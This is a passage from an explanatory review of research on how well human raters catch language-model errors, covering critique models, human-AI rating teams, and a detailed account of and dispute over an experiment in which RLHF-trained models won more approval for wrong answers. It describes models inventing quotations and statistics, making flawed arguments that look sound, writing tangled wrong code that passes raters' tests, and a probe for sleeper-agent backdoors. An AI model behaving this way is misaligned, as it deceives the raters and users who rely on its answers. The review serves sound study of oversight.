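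Raters miss many errors even when they have plenty of time. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues, 2023), programmers had about two minutes per answer and overlooked errors in 39% of the wrong ones. The contractors in McAleese and colleagues' study took a median of about 50 minutes to review a short program and still found far fewer bugs than language models did. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), people working alone with no time limit found a deliberately hidden flaw in a summary only 27% of the time. Time is not the only obstacle, but the tasks differ too much for these results to show how much extra time helps.

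Measuring how time changes what raters catch would mean giving randomly chosen raters different amounts of time for the same answers. None of these three studies did so. Wen and colleagues used one limit for each task, 3 minutes for one and 10 for the other. Recording how long people take can mislead. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), annotators reviewed suggested annotations that contained built-in errors, and those who spent more time overcorrected more often. The researchers suggest that people who look for longer may start to see errors that aren't there, or that unsure people both take longer and flag more. If uncertainty is the cause, a longer limit wouldn't increase overcorrection.

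### What experts notice

Kabir and colleagues gave 12 programmers eight questions from the programming Q&A site Stack Overflow, each with one answer by ChatGPT and one by a person, in random order and in the same format. Most of the programmers were students, with three to eight years of experience. Each had 20 minutes and judged the answers to about five of the questions. They could search the web and run code, but they couldn't look at Stack Overflow or ask ChatGPT the question.

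All 12 participants ran code from at least one answer, but they often missed errors that were slow to check, such as those that required running a program or reading long documentation. When Kabir and colleagues asked why, seven participants mentioned ChatGPT's thorough, readable explanations and six mentioned their own lack of expertise. The researchers found no significant link between familiarity with a topic and overlooking errors in it, but participants rated their own familiarity, and 12 people are too few to rule out a sizeable effect.

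Participants in this version of the study preferred ChatGPT's answer 35% of the time, compared with the 39% that Hosking and colleagues cite. Of the ChatGPT answers they preferred, 77% were wrong. ChatGPT got five of the eight questions (63%) wrong, so participants showed no sign of favoring its correct answers. The answers came from GPT-3.5, which is much weaker than today's models. Newer models make fewer errors, but their remaining errors may be harder to find.

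In 2023, Rein and colleagues compared experts and non-experts more directly using GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions meant to be "Google-proof". Experts in the relevant field did much better than skilled people from other fields, even though the non-experts could search the web. Someone new to a field may not know which search results matter or how to apply them. McAleese and colleagues cite models' strong results on GPQA in arguing that typical people can no longer evaluate models' output consistently without help. However, GPQA tests answering questions, and checking an answer may be easier if it sets out its reasoning, or harder if that reasoning is persuasive but wrong.

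Some errors are visible only to someone who knows the subject. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), a model asked to compare older and newer studies gave generic contrasts and missed the main advance in method. A reader who didn't know about the advance would see nothing wrong with such an answer. Five of the ten experts who reviewed the model's answers worried that plausible errors would mislead non-experts, though the study didn't test this.

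Experts also disagree with crowdworkers about qualities that seem to need no special knowledge. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) found that in 48% of conversations with replies that experts considered dismissive, at least one crowdworker thought the reply validated the other person's feelings or showed understanding. One crowdworker is a low threshold, especially when many read each reply. But if only one person rates each reply, a single lenient rater is enough to reward a dismissive one.

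A developer who wants expert raters can't rely on people to identify themselves as experts. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) asked people whether "they" in a sentence referred to one person or several. Crowdworkers who claimed expertise in English were right 68.5% of the time, compared with 69.0% for those who didn't. Locally recruited students with expertise in English were right 80.8% of the time. The researchers suspect that crowdworkers didn't take "expertise in English" to mean training in linguistics. Testing crowdworkers on sample questions would have been a better way to select them.

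### What pay and quality checks can fix

Even an expert can rate carelessly. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, name exhaustion and lack of expertise as common reasons for poor ratings. They model an annotator who treats a share $\theta$ of comparisons carefully and chooses at random on the rest. If $p$ is the chance that a careful annotator chooses the correct answer, then

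$$P(\text{correct choice}) = \theta p + \frac{1-\theta}{2}$$

If better pay raises $\theta$ from 60% to 100%, the chance of a correct choice rises from 74% to 90% on a comparison that careful annotators usually get right ($p = 0.9$). But it falls from 38% to 30% on a comparison where a persuasive mistake fools most of them ($p = 0.3$), because careful annotators follow their judgment more closely even when it is wrong.

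Developers can check whether annotators are making an effort by mixing in questions with known answers. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, compared two versions of this check on 90 annotators. One was an instruction such as "Please select the first option", a common attention check in surveys. The other was a golden question, an ordinary-looking comparison with a clear answer. The researchers compared annotators who passed every check with those who failed at least one, and found a larger gap in accuracy on the remaining questions when the checks were golden questions. One likely reason is that an annotator can follow an explicit instruction without reading the answers properly.

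To find golden questions, the team picked the comparisons on which a reward model's predictions were most confident. On most of the six datasets, the most confident tenth of predictions matched the human choice over 90% of the time. These comparisons test annotators' effort fairly because the answers are clear, but they exclude the hard cases that would test knowledge. If annotators share a mistake, a reward model trained on their choices may also confidently predict the wrong answer. The researchers suggest that experts screen the questions before use. To test knowledge as well, a developer would have to add hard-to-spot errors that experts have confirmed, then assign difficult topics to the annotators who catch them.

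Annotators who earn a bonus for passing a test can also reduce their effort until they only just pass, if the test measures quality precisely. In the model of *How Humans Help LLMs*, the company therefore does worse than one that could observe quality directly. When the number of monitored ratings, $n$, is large, this gap shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n\log n}$ for a pass-or-fail bonus and $1/n$ for pay that rises steadily with measured quality. At those rates, going from 25 monitored ratings to 100 would cut the gap by about 58% in the first case and 75% in the second. The result is mathematical, so it doesn't show how much any particular bonus improves real ratings.

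### Critiques that point to a flaw

A rater who misses an error because they never suspected it may recognise it once someone points it out. Saunders and colleagues tested this with critiques, short comments that each describe one flaw. They trained a language model to summarise one aspect of a passage, such as a story's setting, and to write critiques of such summaries. One summary described a story set in the video game Minecraft as taking place in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that it should mention the game. A rater can check a comment like that much faster than they could come up with it.

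Labelers listed every flaw they could find in a summary, reading only as much of the passage as they needed. In half the conditions, they also saw up to eight model-written critiques, which they could adopt with a click. The most useful comparison uses summaries that people wrote to mislead. The writer of each summary recorded the hidden flaw, then checked whether labelers had found it and whether the other flaws labelers reported were real.

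| | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Labelers found the hidden flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Share of reported flaws that were valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid flaws reported per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |

The critiques barely changed the share of reports that were valid, but labelers made more reports, both valid and invalid. Based on the figures, invalid reports rose from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary. Labelers took only slightly longer with assistance, so extra time doesn't explain the improvement. They still missed more than half of the hidden flaws.

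Labelers also rated the model's ordinary summaries more harshly when they were shown critiques. They found flaws in 78% of these summaries with critiques and 54% without, and their average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 on a seven-point scale. Most of the extra flaws were minor, and these summaries had no recorded flaws to check against, so some of the harsher ratings may have been undeserved.

McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI applied the idea to code that ChatGPT had written in response to real requests. They used RLHF to train a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to write critiques. Such a critic can also learn to write complaints that only sound right, so the researchers had contractors insert subtle bugs into the code and describe each one before rating critiques of it. The contractors then knew at least one thing that a good critique should mention. Raters agreed with one another less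 about critiques of unmodified code, and critics trained only on those ratings performed much worse.

To compare CriticGPT with people, the team asked contractors from the pool used to train ChatGPT to review code. The contractors had a median of five years' experience programming in Python, and they could run the code and consult manuals. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than they did, and so did ordinary ChatGPT when asked for a critique. McAleese and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, then to missing knowledge, for instance of particular code libraries, and then to the difficulty of the bugs.

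Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to the contractors' more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs and 63% of the time on errors ChatGPT made on its own. A contractor had already caught each of those natural errors, so they were probably easier for people to find than typical ChatGPT errors. The researchers say some people could surely outperform the models, and that they tested the kind of contractors who rate ChatGPT's answers in practice.

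Critiques also exposed errors in existing training data. The team ran CriticGPT on answers that one contractor had rated "flawless", most of them unrelated to code. When it reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer again with the critique. In 24% of these reviews, the contractor said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. In a separate test, contractors without critiques gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged. Some contractors may also have accepted false complaints.

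McAleese and colleagues assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better model after training. Testing this would have required training separate models on ratings made with and without critiques, which was too expensive. They note that the assumption could fail if a critic removes some of the raters' biases but adds consistent ones of its own.

### Whether teams beat people and models

In the team condition, contractors started from CriticGPT's draft critique. They often kept or deleted its comments and less often added their own. The teams' critiques were more comprehensive than those of contractors working alone, but no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's. The main benefit was that teams invented fewer problems and raised fewer trivial complaints than CriticGPT did alone, though more than contractors did alone.

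A critic model can catch more errors by listing more possible problems, so comparing catch rates alone would be unfair. McAleese and colleagues therefore varied how many comments the critic made and compared thoroughness with false alarms at each setting. Teams of humans and the critic did better than the critic alone at any setting, because they were as thorough but raised fewer false alarms. The researchers don't know which balance between the two would be best for RLHF.

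In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that combining people with an AI rater was more accurate than using either alone. They used 1,918 sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's language model, each with a gold label of accurate or inaccurate. The AI rater searched the web, quoted evidence and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and took the most common verdict. They measured the AI's confidence as the share of valid runs that agreed with this verdict.

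The AI gave the final verdict when its confidence was above 62%. People rated the remaining 280 sentences. On these, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, and the majority verdict of unassisted raters was right 71.3% of the time.

| Who decided | Accuracy on all sentences |
|---|---|
| One person | 75.1% |
| A majority of the people who rated the sentence | 80.6% |
| AI | 87.7% |
| AI, with people deciding the 280 uncertain cases | 89.3% |
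| The same, with people seeing search results and quotations | 91.3% |

Sending the uncertain cases to people corrected about 31 sentences overall, and showing those people the evidence corrected about 38 more. These gains depended on a reasonably accurate confidence score and on people doing better than the AI where it was unsure. The researchers chose the 62% threshold because it worked well on the same sentences, so the gain may be slightly smaller on new ones, though a range of other thresholds also helped. The gold labels came from careful human raters, so a mistake those raters shared with a participant would count as correct.

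The effect of assistance depended heavily on its form. Jain and colleagues tested nine versions on the uncertain cases, with different raters for each. Raters who saw only search results and selected quotations were right 79.3% of the time on sentences that the AI had judged correctly, compared with 71.3% for unassisted raters. On sentences that the AI had misjudged, they did no worse (64.0%) than unassisted raters (61.5%). Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts raised accuracy to 86% when the AI was right but significantly reduced it when the AI was wrong, with no clear overall gain. A one-round debate between two AI arguments neither helped nor hurt, perhaps because raters ignored it.

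The benefit disappeared as raters gained practice. In a later round with the same pool of raters, unassisted accuracy on all the sentences rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. Leaving the uncertain cases to people was still more accurate than using the AI alone, at 90.3%, but seeing the evidence no longer helped the raters. Showing them everything, including the AI's verdict and confidence, now made them less accurate than giving them no assistance. A developer who adopts an assistant because it helps new raters may therefore have to test it again after a few months.

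Jain and colleagues also cite a 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that teams of people and AI frequently do worse than the better of the two alone. Jain and colleagues' own results suggest that this happens because, when the AI is usually better, people add mistakes by overruling it and contribute nothing if they always follow it. They avoided both problems by asking people only about cases where people had an advantage. However, people would still not see such cases if the critic was confident but wrong.

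### Invented problems, over-trust and shared blind spots

Checking a critique takes some of the same skills as checking an answer. *EduPanel* (2026) tested how well experts could spot errors that researchers had planted in an AI system's assessments of teaching videos. The experts caught 44% of the errors and wrongly disputed 10% of the correct outputs. They often noticed that something was wrong with the AI's ratings but rarely changed their own.

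False alarms matter more as models improve. Suppose reviewers with these rates check 100 answers, 20 of them wrong. They catch about 9 errors and wrongly dispute 8 correct answers. If only 2 of the 100 answers are wrong, they catch about 1 error and wrongly dispute 10 correct answers. A critic with the same rates would then raise about ten false alarms for every real error it caught. Raters would penalise good answers if they believed it, and miss the occasional real error if they learned to ignore it.

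Critics that find more errors also tend to report more problems overall. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) found this pattern when AI systems reviewed research papers containing 100 planted errors. The best single model, GPT-5.5, caught 71 and the worst system caught 30. These counts are approximate because another language model decided which complaints matched a planted error, and people checked only a few of its decisions.

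Running the same model several times on those papers found no more errors. This matters when a model reviews its own work or that of a closely related model, because a reviewer that lacks the knowledge to avoid a mistake may also fail to recognise it. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared reviews of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that contained 150 planted errors. Two separate reviews by the model that had written the material found 42.7% of the errors between them, while one review by that model and one by another company's model found 56.7%. But two reviews by the second model alone did almost as well, so it may just have been a better reviewer. Song also couldn't verify some of the original records.

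Using a different company's model doesn't guarantee different mistakes either. Song cites a 2025 analysis by Kim and colleagues, who compared hundreds of language models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Mistakes were more alike among larger and more accurate models.

People and models can catch different errors. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compared models with experts on research papers about microbes and cancer. A human evaluator found four errors in how results were presented. GPT-5 found one of these and three others that the evaluator had missed. When asked about the papers' limitations, the models tended to name the same ones, while the experts named different ones. A second model may therefore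 add less than a second expert, although the study didn't test combinations.

A critic may also fail to report a flaw that it can detect. Saunders and colleagues found that their models were better at telling good answers from bad ones than at explaining what was wrong, with no clear sign that this gap narrowed in larger models. A developer can use such a model's score to decide which answers to check more closely, but if the critique omits the real flaw, the rater still has to find it.

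## The main experiment on models misleading raters, and the dispute over it

The studies of time, expertise and assistance tested raters on outputs from fixed models, so they don't show what happens to raters' mistakes once a developer trains a model to win approval. Wen and colleagues had people judge a model's outputs before and after such training and compared the verdicts with gold labels. After training, raters accepted more wrong outputs, but the model was hardly any better at the tasks. This is the best-known experiment on rater exploitation, but another team examined the code and concluded that flaws in the training setup may have produced much of the effect.

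The dispute is largely about the word "unintended", which the U in U-Sophistry stands for. Other researchers had already made models misleading on purpose, for instance by telling them to deceive people or by training them on examples of bad behaviour. Wen and colleagues call this I-Sophistry, for "intended". They wanted to know whether models would also mislead people under "standard, innocuous practices". They claim both that the trained models fooled people and that the training was ordinary, but the evidence for the first claim is much better than for the second.

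### Two tasks and three training rewards

The reading task came from QuALITY, a collection of questions about passages that average about 5,000 tokens. Each question had four possible answers, and the team kept only the right one and the most tempting wrong one. The model had to choose between them and write an argument for its choice. Three to five people with no time limit had established which answer was right.

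The programming task came from APPS, a collection of difficult algorithmic problems to solve in Python, each with its own set of tests.

For reading, the team started with Llama 2 7B and trained it to imitate 531 answers and arguments from the debate experiments of Michael and colleagues. For programming, they started with DeepSeek-Coder 7B and trained it on reference solutions. Both models have about 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which was small even in 2024. The team then trained them further with proximal policy optimization, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, using three different rewards:

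- a task-specific reward for reading, from a reward model trained on people's judgments of arguments in Khan and colleagues' experiments
- a general reward for reading, from a reward model trained on 38,716 comparisons by users of Chatbot Arena
- a programming reward of 1 if the program passed the two easiest tests for the problem, and 0 otherwise

The programming reward contained no human feedback because the team had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model. Raters in the pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the team imitated them by rewarding the model for passing the two easiest tests, meaning those that the most programs from the starting model passed. Passing these two tests correlated with raters' verdicts at 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between raters. Passing all the tests correlated with the verdicts at 0.49, so the reward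 matched raters' judgments more closely than a reward for full correctness would have.

### How people judged the outputs

For the reading task, the team hired 45 people through the freelance site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They kept 35 after a trial round, dropping people who were very inaccurate, especially those who simply agreed with the model. For the programming task, they kept 10 of 20 university students with experience in Python, dropping those who cheated or wrote careless tests. The remaining raters were therefore probably more careful than an unscreened group.

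Raters on the reading task could see the passage and had three minutes per answer. A passage of 5,000 tokens is roughly 3,700 words, so finishing it in that time would mean reading more than 1,200 words a minute. Raters had to look for the relevant parts instead, often guided by the argument they were judging. Programmers had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests.

The pay rewarded correct verdicts. In the reading task, raters earned \$3 for a correct verdict and \$1.50 otherwise. In the programming task, pay also depended on stated confidence:

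| Stated confidence in the verdict | Pay if correct | Pay if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | \$9 | \$1 |
| 75% | \$4 | \$2 |
| Unsure | \$2 | \$2 |

If a programmer's verdict has probability $p$ of being correct, claiming certainty earns $1 + 8p$ dollars on average and claiming 75% confidence earns $2 + 2p$. Claiming certainty pays more whenever $p$ is above one sixth, so even a programmer who was guessing would earn most by doing it. The team wanted to discourage people from answering "unsure", and they warn against reading the confidence figures as true probabilities. The scheme paid the same for correct approvals and correct rejections, so it gave raters no reason to favour either.

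The team sampled 250 questions for each dataset. The starting and trained models were both right on 100 of them and both wrong on another 100, and only one model was right on the remaining 50. The team then reweighted the verdicts to match the models' usual mix of outputs. Raters didn't know which model had produced an output, and none saw the same question twice.

### More approval without more correct answers

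| Task and training reward | Change in approval rate | Rater error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose, but correctness barely increased in any of the three runs, and raters approved many more of the wrong outputs. In the first filtering example, the false positive rate also rose, but accuracy improved. Given the team's sampling method, the three runs' false positive rates are based on roughly 100 questions each, so a rise of 18 points or more would be unlikely to occur by chance.

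After the model was trained with the task-specific reward, raters misjudged 58.5% of its reading answers, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. Suppose that half of the answers were right, and let $h$ be the share of right answers that raters approved and $d$ the share of wrong answers they approved. The error rate is then $\tfrac{1}{2}(1-h) + \tfrac{1}{2}d$, so an error rate of 58.5% means that raters would have approved wrong answers more often than right ones, by 17 percentage points ($d - h = 0.17$). Undecided raters, who counted as rejecting the answer, may account for part of this.

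The error rate rose for most raters, not just a few gullible ones. In the reading task, it rose for 71% of raters with the task-specific reward and 76% with the general one. In the programming task, it rose for nine of the ten raters. The average increase had a p-value of 0.003 for both rewards in the reading task and 0.049 in the programming task. (A p-value is the probability of a change at least this large if training had no effect on raters' errors.) The programming result is just below the usual threshold of 0.05, partly because there were so few raters.

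Training also changed how confident raters were when they approved wrong outputs. In the reading task, they more often claimed to be completely certain. In the programming task, most of the increase in wrong approvals was at 75% confidence, even though claiming certainty would have paid better. The team suspects that programmers knew the problems were hard and didn't want to declare a program free of bugs.

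### How wrong outputs got past the raters

The starting model for the reading task already invented evidence, but much of it was nonsensical or irrelevant. The trained model's inventions were more convincing. One question was what would happen if funds were redirected to open-access journals, which are free to read. The trained model wrongly answered that publishers would get more money, and supported this with a long quotation full of figures about the British, American and Australian economies, which Wen and colleagues describe as fabricated. The rater agreed with the answer, citing the "statement and statistics". Even accurate figures of this kind would not have supported the answer, because they were about national economies and not publishers' income.

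The trained model's arguments were also more consistent. The starting model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other, which raters easily noticed. After training, the model more often stuck to its answer and chose passages that seemed to support it. Some of its arguments contained a faulty step that was hard to see. In one, the model correctly noted that hybrid journals let authors pay to make an article free to read, then concluded that these journals practise "green" open access, which normally means that authors deposit copies of their articles elsewhere. The rater thought the logic was reasonable.

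In the programming task, the trained model wrote wrong programs that passed every test the raters came up with. For one problem, its program passed 26.8% of the APPS tests, while the starting model's program passed 58.3%. The starting model's program was easier to reject because it put a key step in a separate function, where a rater could find the mistake. The trained model's program used nested loops and conditions with no separate functions, so the rater couldn't easily follow it and relied on a few tests, all of which the program passed.

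Measurements of the wrong programs show the same tendency. After training, the model's wrong programs had fewer separate functions and higher cyclomatic complexity, a measure based on the number of independent paths through the code. They also contained fewer of the mistakes raters look for first. In one problem, the program had to determine whether a cinema clerk could give change to everyone in a queue. The starting model's program checked the banknotes of the two previous customers, and the rater saw that this could fail near the front of the queue. The trained model's program was also wrong, but it avoided that mistake and passed five tests.

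The training for programming didn't reward readable code, so the tangled programs may have been a by-product. The team presents these cases as illustrations and doesn't estimate how many of the raters' mistakes each pattern caused.

### Checks on effort, the training code and detection

Raters seem to have tried just as hard when judging the trained model's answers, so lower effort probably does not explain why they made more mistakes. In the reading task they used the full three minutes for both the original and the trained model. Programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, 558 seconds compared with 540, and wrote slightly more tests with more varied inputs.

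The team also trained the reading model with rewards only for choosing the right answer, and the programming model with rewards only for passing every test. People then judged outputs for 160 of the original 250 questions. Correctness rose, and the false positive rate rose much less than in the main runs. The team takes this as evidence that its training code worked and that the flawed rewards caused the models to exploit raters.

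For the reading task, that comparison is weaker than it looks because the correctness reward ignored the argument. Training therefore did nothing to make arguments more convincing, and the arguments left many raters undecided. Their indecision alone would have kept the false positive rate low, even if they hadn't noticed a mistake. The programming comparison is more informative because a program needs no accompanying argument, and raters' confidence became a better guide to whether the program was correct.

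Finally, the team tested whether a method for detecting deliberately misleading models also works on its RLHF-trained programming model. Earlier researchers had studied a "sleeper agent", a model trained to write flawed code when a certain trigger appears in the prompt. They built a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity. Given one flawed and one sound program picked at random, the probe scored the flawed one higher 99.3% of the time. On the RLHF-trained model, a similar probe did little better than guessing, even after the team tried many settings. This may be because the sleeper agent's training tied flawed code to a recognisable trigger, whereas a model that has only learned to pass easy tests may have no internal signal that its program is wrong.

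### The passages missing from training

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll describe problems with the experiment. They first posted the critique in December 2025, and ICLR later included it in its 2026 conference programme. They argue that the experiment provides little evidence of how strongly standard RLHF with paid annotators leads models to mislead people. They don't dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and they say models have misled people in products trained on user feedback.

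They had planned to extend the experiment to feedback from AI systems and began by rerunning the reading task with the general reward. As in the original experiment, the training reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. But they noticed that the trained model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. The original team hadn't known that the starting model it released already chose B 88.5% of the time. A model that always gives the same letter is right about half the time if the correct answers are evenly split between A and B.

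A likely reason is that the code cut the policy's input to 482 tokens during training, so the policy saw only the beginning of each passage. The passages averaged 5,000 tokens and Llama 2 can take in 4,096, so some cutting was unavoidable, but the limit could have been more than eight times higher. Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full and shortened passages and asked whether the shortened one still contained enough information to settle the question. In about 86–88% of cases, its answer was no.

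A model that answered the remaining 12–14% correctly and guessed on the rest would be right about 56–57% of the time. The original model started at about 52%, so learning to answer correctly could have added only about 5 points. The true limit may be somewhat higher, because GPT-4o was asked whether the shortened passage settled the answer "unambiguously", and a model can sometimes guess well from weaker clues. The original team's run with a correctness reward improved accuracy, so if it used the same shortened passages, the model had at least something to learn from them.

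The two reward models had even less information. They scored the policy's answers using only the question, the two options, and the policy's answer and argument, without any of the passage. The task-specific reward model was also trained on examples without passages. Without the passage, a reward model can favour answers that seem plausible in general, but it can't tell a real quotation from an invented one or detect that an argument leaves out the decisive paragraph.

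The original paper doesn't discuss this choice. An appendix lists the training inputs and mentions no passage, but a reader could easily miss what that implies. Chandna and colleagues consider the missing information a serious bug. They argue that training could do little except make the arguments more persuasive, because the policy could rarely work out the right answer and the reward model couldn't check it.

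### Training again with full passages

To test this, Chandna and colleagues changed three things in the reading task with the general reward. They gave the full passage to both the policy and the reward model. They replaced Llama 2 7B with Llama 3.1 8B, which accepts much longer inputs. They also changed the prompts to have the policy give its reasoning before its answer and to tell the reward model not to trust quotations that didn't match the passage exactly. In another run, they kept the new model and prompts but took the passages away again.

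| Run | Passage during training | Accuracy before and after | Did the training reward rise while accuracy fell? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original setup, Llama 2 | Shortened for the policy, missing for the reward model | about 52% → 50% | Yes |
| New setup, Llama 3.1 | Complete for both | 49% → 72% | No |
| New setup with the passages taken away | Shortened for the policy, missing for the reward model | ended near 50% | No |

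(Elsewhere the critique describes the gain in the new setup as a rise from 36% to 70%. The lower starting figure may reflect responses that ended before giving an answer, which were common early in training.)

With full passages, a reward model trained on ordinary user preferences made the policy much more accurate. This is strong evidence against treating the original reading result as typical of RLHF. The two Llama 3.1 runs used the same model and prompts, so they also show that access to the passage made a large difference.

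In the run without passages, the reward hacking disappeared even though the same information was missing as in the original. This is also a problem for Chandna and colleagues, who write that the original reward hacking is "entirely due" to the missing information. The new model or the new prompts must therefore have removed it, but they didn't test these separately. They argue that the original result would be fragile either way, because it would depend on one model or on unrealistic prompts. That is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the missing passages caused the effect.

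The new prompts could have affected the results by discouraging invented quotations. They told the policy that a fact checker would mark each quotation as verified or unverified, and that unverified ones would count against it. This protection is sensible, but many RLHF systems lack it, so the new setup does more than fix the original's bugs.

Chandna and colleagues count reward hacking only when the training reward rises and accuracy falls, but Wen and colleagues' claim requires only that people's approval rises by more than correctness does. A model whose accuracy stayed near 50% could still have learned to write more convincing arguments for wrong answers. Chandna and colleagues can't rule this out because they didn't have people judge the outputs of any of their runs.

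### The original team's reply

The original researchers answered in a statement printed with the first version of the critique. They said the flaws in the reward models were part of the design. In their view, the experiment is a "model organism", a system that researchers deliberately build with a flaw to study its effects. They hadn't intended the models to deceive people. They never told the models to deceive, trained them on deceptive examples or directly rewarded deception. They also argued that using a reward that can be exploited doesn't make the result intentional, since human preference models and many automatic measures can be exploited too.

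This answers the accusation that they set out to produce misleading models, but it doesn't establish that the training was standard. The original paper had contrasted its "innocuous" practices with experiments that used brittle rewards designed to be exploited, and few readers would have taken it for a study of deliberately flawed reward models. The reply says, correctly, that intentionality is a spectrum, but this means the experiment is closer to the deliberate studies than the paper had suggested.

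The researchers replied to the objection about shortened passages by saying that popular training software often cuts long inputs. They accepted that leading AI companies may have enough computing power to avoid this, but said many others don't. Cutting inputs may well be common, but a developer is much less likely to knowingly train a model on questions when it can't see the evidence for most of the answers.

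Wen and colleagues defended withholding the passages from the reward model, saying this simulated people who don't have time to check a long document. They pointed out that judges in the debate experiments couldn't read the stories either. But those judges saw certified quotations, and some could question the advisers or hear the other side. The people in Wen and colleagues' own study had three minutes with the passage. The reward model had less information than either group because it was given neither the passage nor certified quotations.

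### How much of the result stands

The verdicts of the 45 raters are still valid evidence that people approved more of these trained models' wrong outputs. The critics didn't repeat the human study, and their objections concern how the models came to produce those outputs. The results also show that arguments that exploit a reward model can mislead people who have more information than it does. Raters could look at the passage, but many still accepted arguments that had earned a high reward from a model that had no access to it.

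But the reading results are poor evidence about ordinary RLHF. They show what training did to one small model when most questions were unanswerable from its input and the reward couldn't depend on the passage. Similar conditions could arise in practice, such as when a user asks about a file that neither the model nor the rater opens because the model can't and the rater doesn't try. But the rise of about 24 points in the false positive rate isn't a reliable estimate for systems in which the model can find the answer. Chandna and colleagues tested only the general reward, but they expect the same problem with the task-specific one. This seems likely, since that reward model never saw a passage, even in training.

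Their corrected run doesn't show how often people would approve the new model's mistakes. The table applies to all wrong answers the false positive rates of the original model trained with the general reward, which assumes that the new model's wrong answers would fool raters just as often.

| | Wrong answers per 100 | False positive rate | Wrong answers approved per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model before training | 48 | 46.7% | 22 |
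| Original model after training | 50 | 70.2% | 35 |
| Corrected model after training (assumed false positive rate) | 28 | 70.2% | 20 |

In this example, people would see fewer convincing mistakes than before the original training, even though each mistake would be as likely to fool them as a mistake made after that training. The corrected model's false positive rate could be much lower or higher than assumed, and measuring it would require people to judge the model's answers.

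The critique weakens the programming result less, because the missing passages played no part in it. Chandna and colleagues found that the experiment's code cut short the descriptions of roughly 30–35% of the problems and limited each program to 384 tokens. They suggest that the limit may have encouraged dense code that was harder for raters to read. That could explain some of the tangled programs, but they wrote in December 2025 that they would be somewhat surprised if these flaws accounted for most of the effect. They didn't train a corrected programming model, so how much the flaws mattered is still a guess.

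The programming result also calls for caution because it comes from one small model and ten students. The training reward was a weak automatic test, chosen because it resembled the way those students checked programs, so some carry-over was to be expected. A developer who had all the APPS tests would use all of them, but many real tasks have no complete set of tests, and raters check a few simple cases. For those tasks, the experiment gives a plausible example of how training against a shallow check produces work that passes people's own shallow checks. The model's wrong programs often passed tests that the raters wrote themselves and that the model had never seen during training.

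No replication of the human study is known as of October 2026. The closest later result is from *Machine Bullshit* (2025), which compared a model before and after RLHF. The share of responses that received a perfect rating rose to more than 80%. On the Marketplace benchmark, the model also made more unverified claims and used more empty rhetoric, vague wording and paltering (misleading people with true statements). This supports the broader concern that training can increase satisfaction and misleading language together. It doesn't replicate Wen and colleagues' test, because the raters scored their satisfaction and didn't judge whether answers were correct.

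Other researchers could retest part of the programming result without training anything, since the trained model is public as *MisleadLM-code* (2024). They could have a larger group of programmers judge its outputs alongside those of a comparable starting model, to see whether the effect on raters holds beyond ten students. Finding out whether the shortened problem descriptions and the limit on program length caused the effect would require retraining the model without them.

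## How model errors change after training on feedback

Raters may miss more of a model's mistakes after training for several reasons:

- Leftover errors: training removed the mistakes that were easy to see, and the ones that remain were always hard to see.
- Concealment: training made the model more likely to present a wrong answer in a way that people don't notice. This doesn't require any intent to deceive.
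- Harder tasks: people give a better model harder questions, and they would miss more mistakes on those questions whichever model answered them.

Researchers can give the model the same tasks before and after training and count the convincing errors each time, which rules out harder tasks as the cause of any change. If training only removes visible errors, the number of convincing ones should stay about the same, or rise slightly as some answers that had visible errors now have convincing ones instead. A large rise means that the model now makes convincing errors on tasks where it used to do something else.

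Wen and colleagues calculated false positive rates using only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so neither harder tasks nor the loss of easy questions can explain the increase they found.

### Wrong answers in place of no answer

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest comparison of models' errors. It covers 32 models: ten of OpenAI's GPT models, ten of Meta's LLaMA models and twelve from BLOOM, an open scientific project. Some were "raw" models that had only been pretrained. Developers had trained the others further to follow instructions, and in some cases to be safer.

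Every model answered the same questions, each in 15 wordings. The researchers surveyed people about how hard the questions seemed, then scored each question's difficulty from 0 to 100. A score of 50 means people expect an average person to fail half the time.

| Task | What makes a question harder | Example | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding numbers of up to 100 digits | More carrying | 24427 + 7120 | 35 |
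| Solving anagrams of 3 to 20 letters | More letters | "ngiotuq" | 50 |
| Naming the largest city near another city | A less well-known starting city | Within 98 km of Altea | 93 |
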